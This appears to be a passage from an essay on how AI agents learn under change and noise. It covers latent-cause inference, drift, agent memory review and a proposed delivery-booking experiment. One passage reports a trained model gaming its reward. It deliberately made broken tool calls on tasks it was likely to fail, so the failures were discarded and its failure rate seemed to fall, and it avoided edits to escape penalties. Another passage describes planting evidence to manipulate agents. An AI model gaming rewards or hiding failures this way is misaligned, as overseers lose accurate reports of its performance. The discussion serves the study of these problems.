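Suppose a carrier is late with 5% of parcels in normal weeks and 40% in the holiday season. If an agent initially puts the probability that the holiday pattern has begun at 5%, one late parcel raises it to 30%, two in a row to 77% and three to 96%. The agent can then switch to its holiday estimate and save the normal one to use again in January. An agent with a calendar could expect the delays before the first parcel is late.

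Animals show signs of similar recall. Durstewitz and colleagues note that animals suppress a behavior that stops earning rewards but don't forget it, and the behavior can return rapidly when the rewards return. After a rule changes, an animal's performance often jumps instead of improving gradually, and activity in its prefrontal cortex shifts just as suddenly. These jumps also happen with rules that are new to the animal, so a jump alone doesn't prove that the animal has recalled an old situation.

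Cossu and colleagues distinguish real drift, where the same input now needs a different answer, from virtual drift, where new kinds of input appear but the old answers remain right for the old inputs. This distinction helps to decide what knowledge to keep. If a furniture company starts shipping medical supplies, its agent should add a rule for them without changing the rule for sofas. Many data-stream methods discard old knowledge after a drift and have to relearn it from scratch if the earlier conditions return.

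Recognizing situations still requires a learner to separate change from noise. If the carrier were late with 20% of parcels in normal weeks, three late parcels in a row would raise the probability of the holiday pattern only to 30%. The learner also has to decide when a situation is new. It may treat every unusual week as a separate situation with almost no data, or add situations too reluctantly and blend December with June. Drift detectors that monitor the error rate aren't enough to identify a new situation, because more noise also causes more errors.

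An agent that uses latent-cause inference therefore still has to separate change from noise, but it also has to decide whether a change is a new situation or the return of an old one. Sometimes the right response is to switch to a different stored estimate instead of changing the learning rate.

### What inferring the mix cannot do

Estimating the mix of change and noise takes many outcomes. Even an ideal analysis of 50 outcomes left a standard error of about 0.10 in the best learning rate for the slow bird. A health app that prompts someone twice a day needs almost a month to collect that many, and the person's routine may change in the meantime. The app can't simply send more prompts, because people stop using apps that bother them, as Gazi and colleagues point out. Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to take on longer tasks and to get clearer but less frequent feedback. That feedback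 would be less noisy, but the mix would be harder to estimate from fewer outcomes.

An agent can postpone part of the decision by keeping the original record until later outcomes help show whether a surprise was change or noise. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a similar difficulty, which is that agents have to decide what is worth remembering before they know what comes next. Dreaming lets them revise their notes later.

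*Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨亮, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, describes how Claude wrote down the wrong location for a building while playing *Pokémon Red*, then followed its own note and went in circles. During dreaming, Claude compared the note with the original log and corrected the note, and it later got past that part of the game. This kind of review works only if the log still exists, and the agent has to act on its best guess until the review.

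Inference also fails when the agent's own actions change the evidence. Composer's training system originally discarded examples in which the model had used a tool incorrectly. The model learned to deliberately make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Suppose an agent fails 30 tasks out of 100 and hides 20 of the failures this way. The record then contains 10 failures in 80 tasks, so the failure rate seems to have fallen from 30% to 12.5%. The drop is lasting and isn't caused by noise, so even a learner that separates change from noise perfectly would conclude that the agent had improved.

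Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward never penalized it for code it hadn't written. Through monitoring, Jackson and colleagues noticed that the share of replies with edits had begun to fall sharply, and they changed the reward. Both fixes corrected how the system collected and scored its evidence, which no choice of learning rate would have done.

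Anyone who controls the evidence an agent sees can make it learn faster or slower. Repeated demands can pass for a real change, while scattered, contradictory messages look like noise and slow the agent's learning. A competitor could send an agent random complaints to make it slower to notice a real problem. Dreaming can spread what one agent has learned to others, so planted evidence could affect them too, although developers can review the changes first.

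### A test that would decide

A decisive test would vary volatility and noise independently, and separately for the agent's goal and for a fact it needs. For example, an agent could book deliveries for a simulated manager. The fact would be a carrier's average delivery time, with individual delivery times varying randomly around it. The goal would be the manager's preferred balance between speed and cost, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each message from the manager would give a number that varies randomly around the true preference.

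Researchers could use the volatility and noise levels from the bird game, shrinking both variances by the same factor so the preference stays on the scale. The goal and the fact would each have two levels of volatility and two of noise, making 16 combinations. With 200 rounds in each combination, the standard error of an ideal estimate for the slow bird would be roughly half what it is after 50 rounds. In the main version, the true values should drift gradually, because jumps can make average learning rates misleading.

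In every round, the agent would predict the next delivery time and the manager's next figure before making a booking. The predictions would show its learning rate for each quantity, and the booking would show whether it acts on what it has learned. When only delivery times become more volatile, the learning rate for the manager's figure should stay the same. If it rises too, the agent is using one rate for both.

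The researchers would test whether separating change from noise improves behavior by randomly assigning agents to different kinds of help. One group would get running estimates of volatility and noise for each quantity, another the best fixed learning rate for the whole test, and a third only the raw record. A fourth group would have memories that stay frozen between periodic updates, and a fifth would have a goal that only a formal instruction can change. In a second version, both quantities would jump between a few recurring levels, so that the researchers could also test announcements and recall. They should run the test separately for agents that learn through weights, through memory and through context, and decide in advance how small a difference counts as a tie.

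| View | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Agents need to infer the mix | Agents with separate estimates of volatility and noise drift less and adapt faster than all the other groups |
| A fixed rate is enough | Agents with the best fixed rate do equally well, even in the most extreme combinations |
| Periodic retraining is enough | Agents with frozen memories do equally well at an update interval that operators could afford |
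| Announcements are enough | Agents told about each jump do equally well, and estimates of the mix add nothing |
| Locking the goal is enough | Estimates of the mix improve predictions of delivery times but don't reduce errors about the goal |
| Recognizing situations is enough | Agents that recall earlier levels do equally well when those levels return, without estimates of the mix |
| Goal drift is not a learning-rate error | Agents predict the manager's preference correctly but make bookings that go against it |
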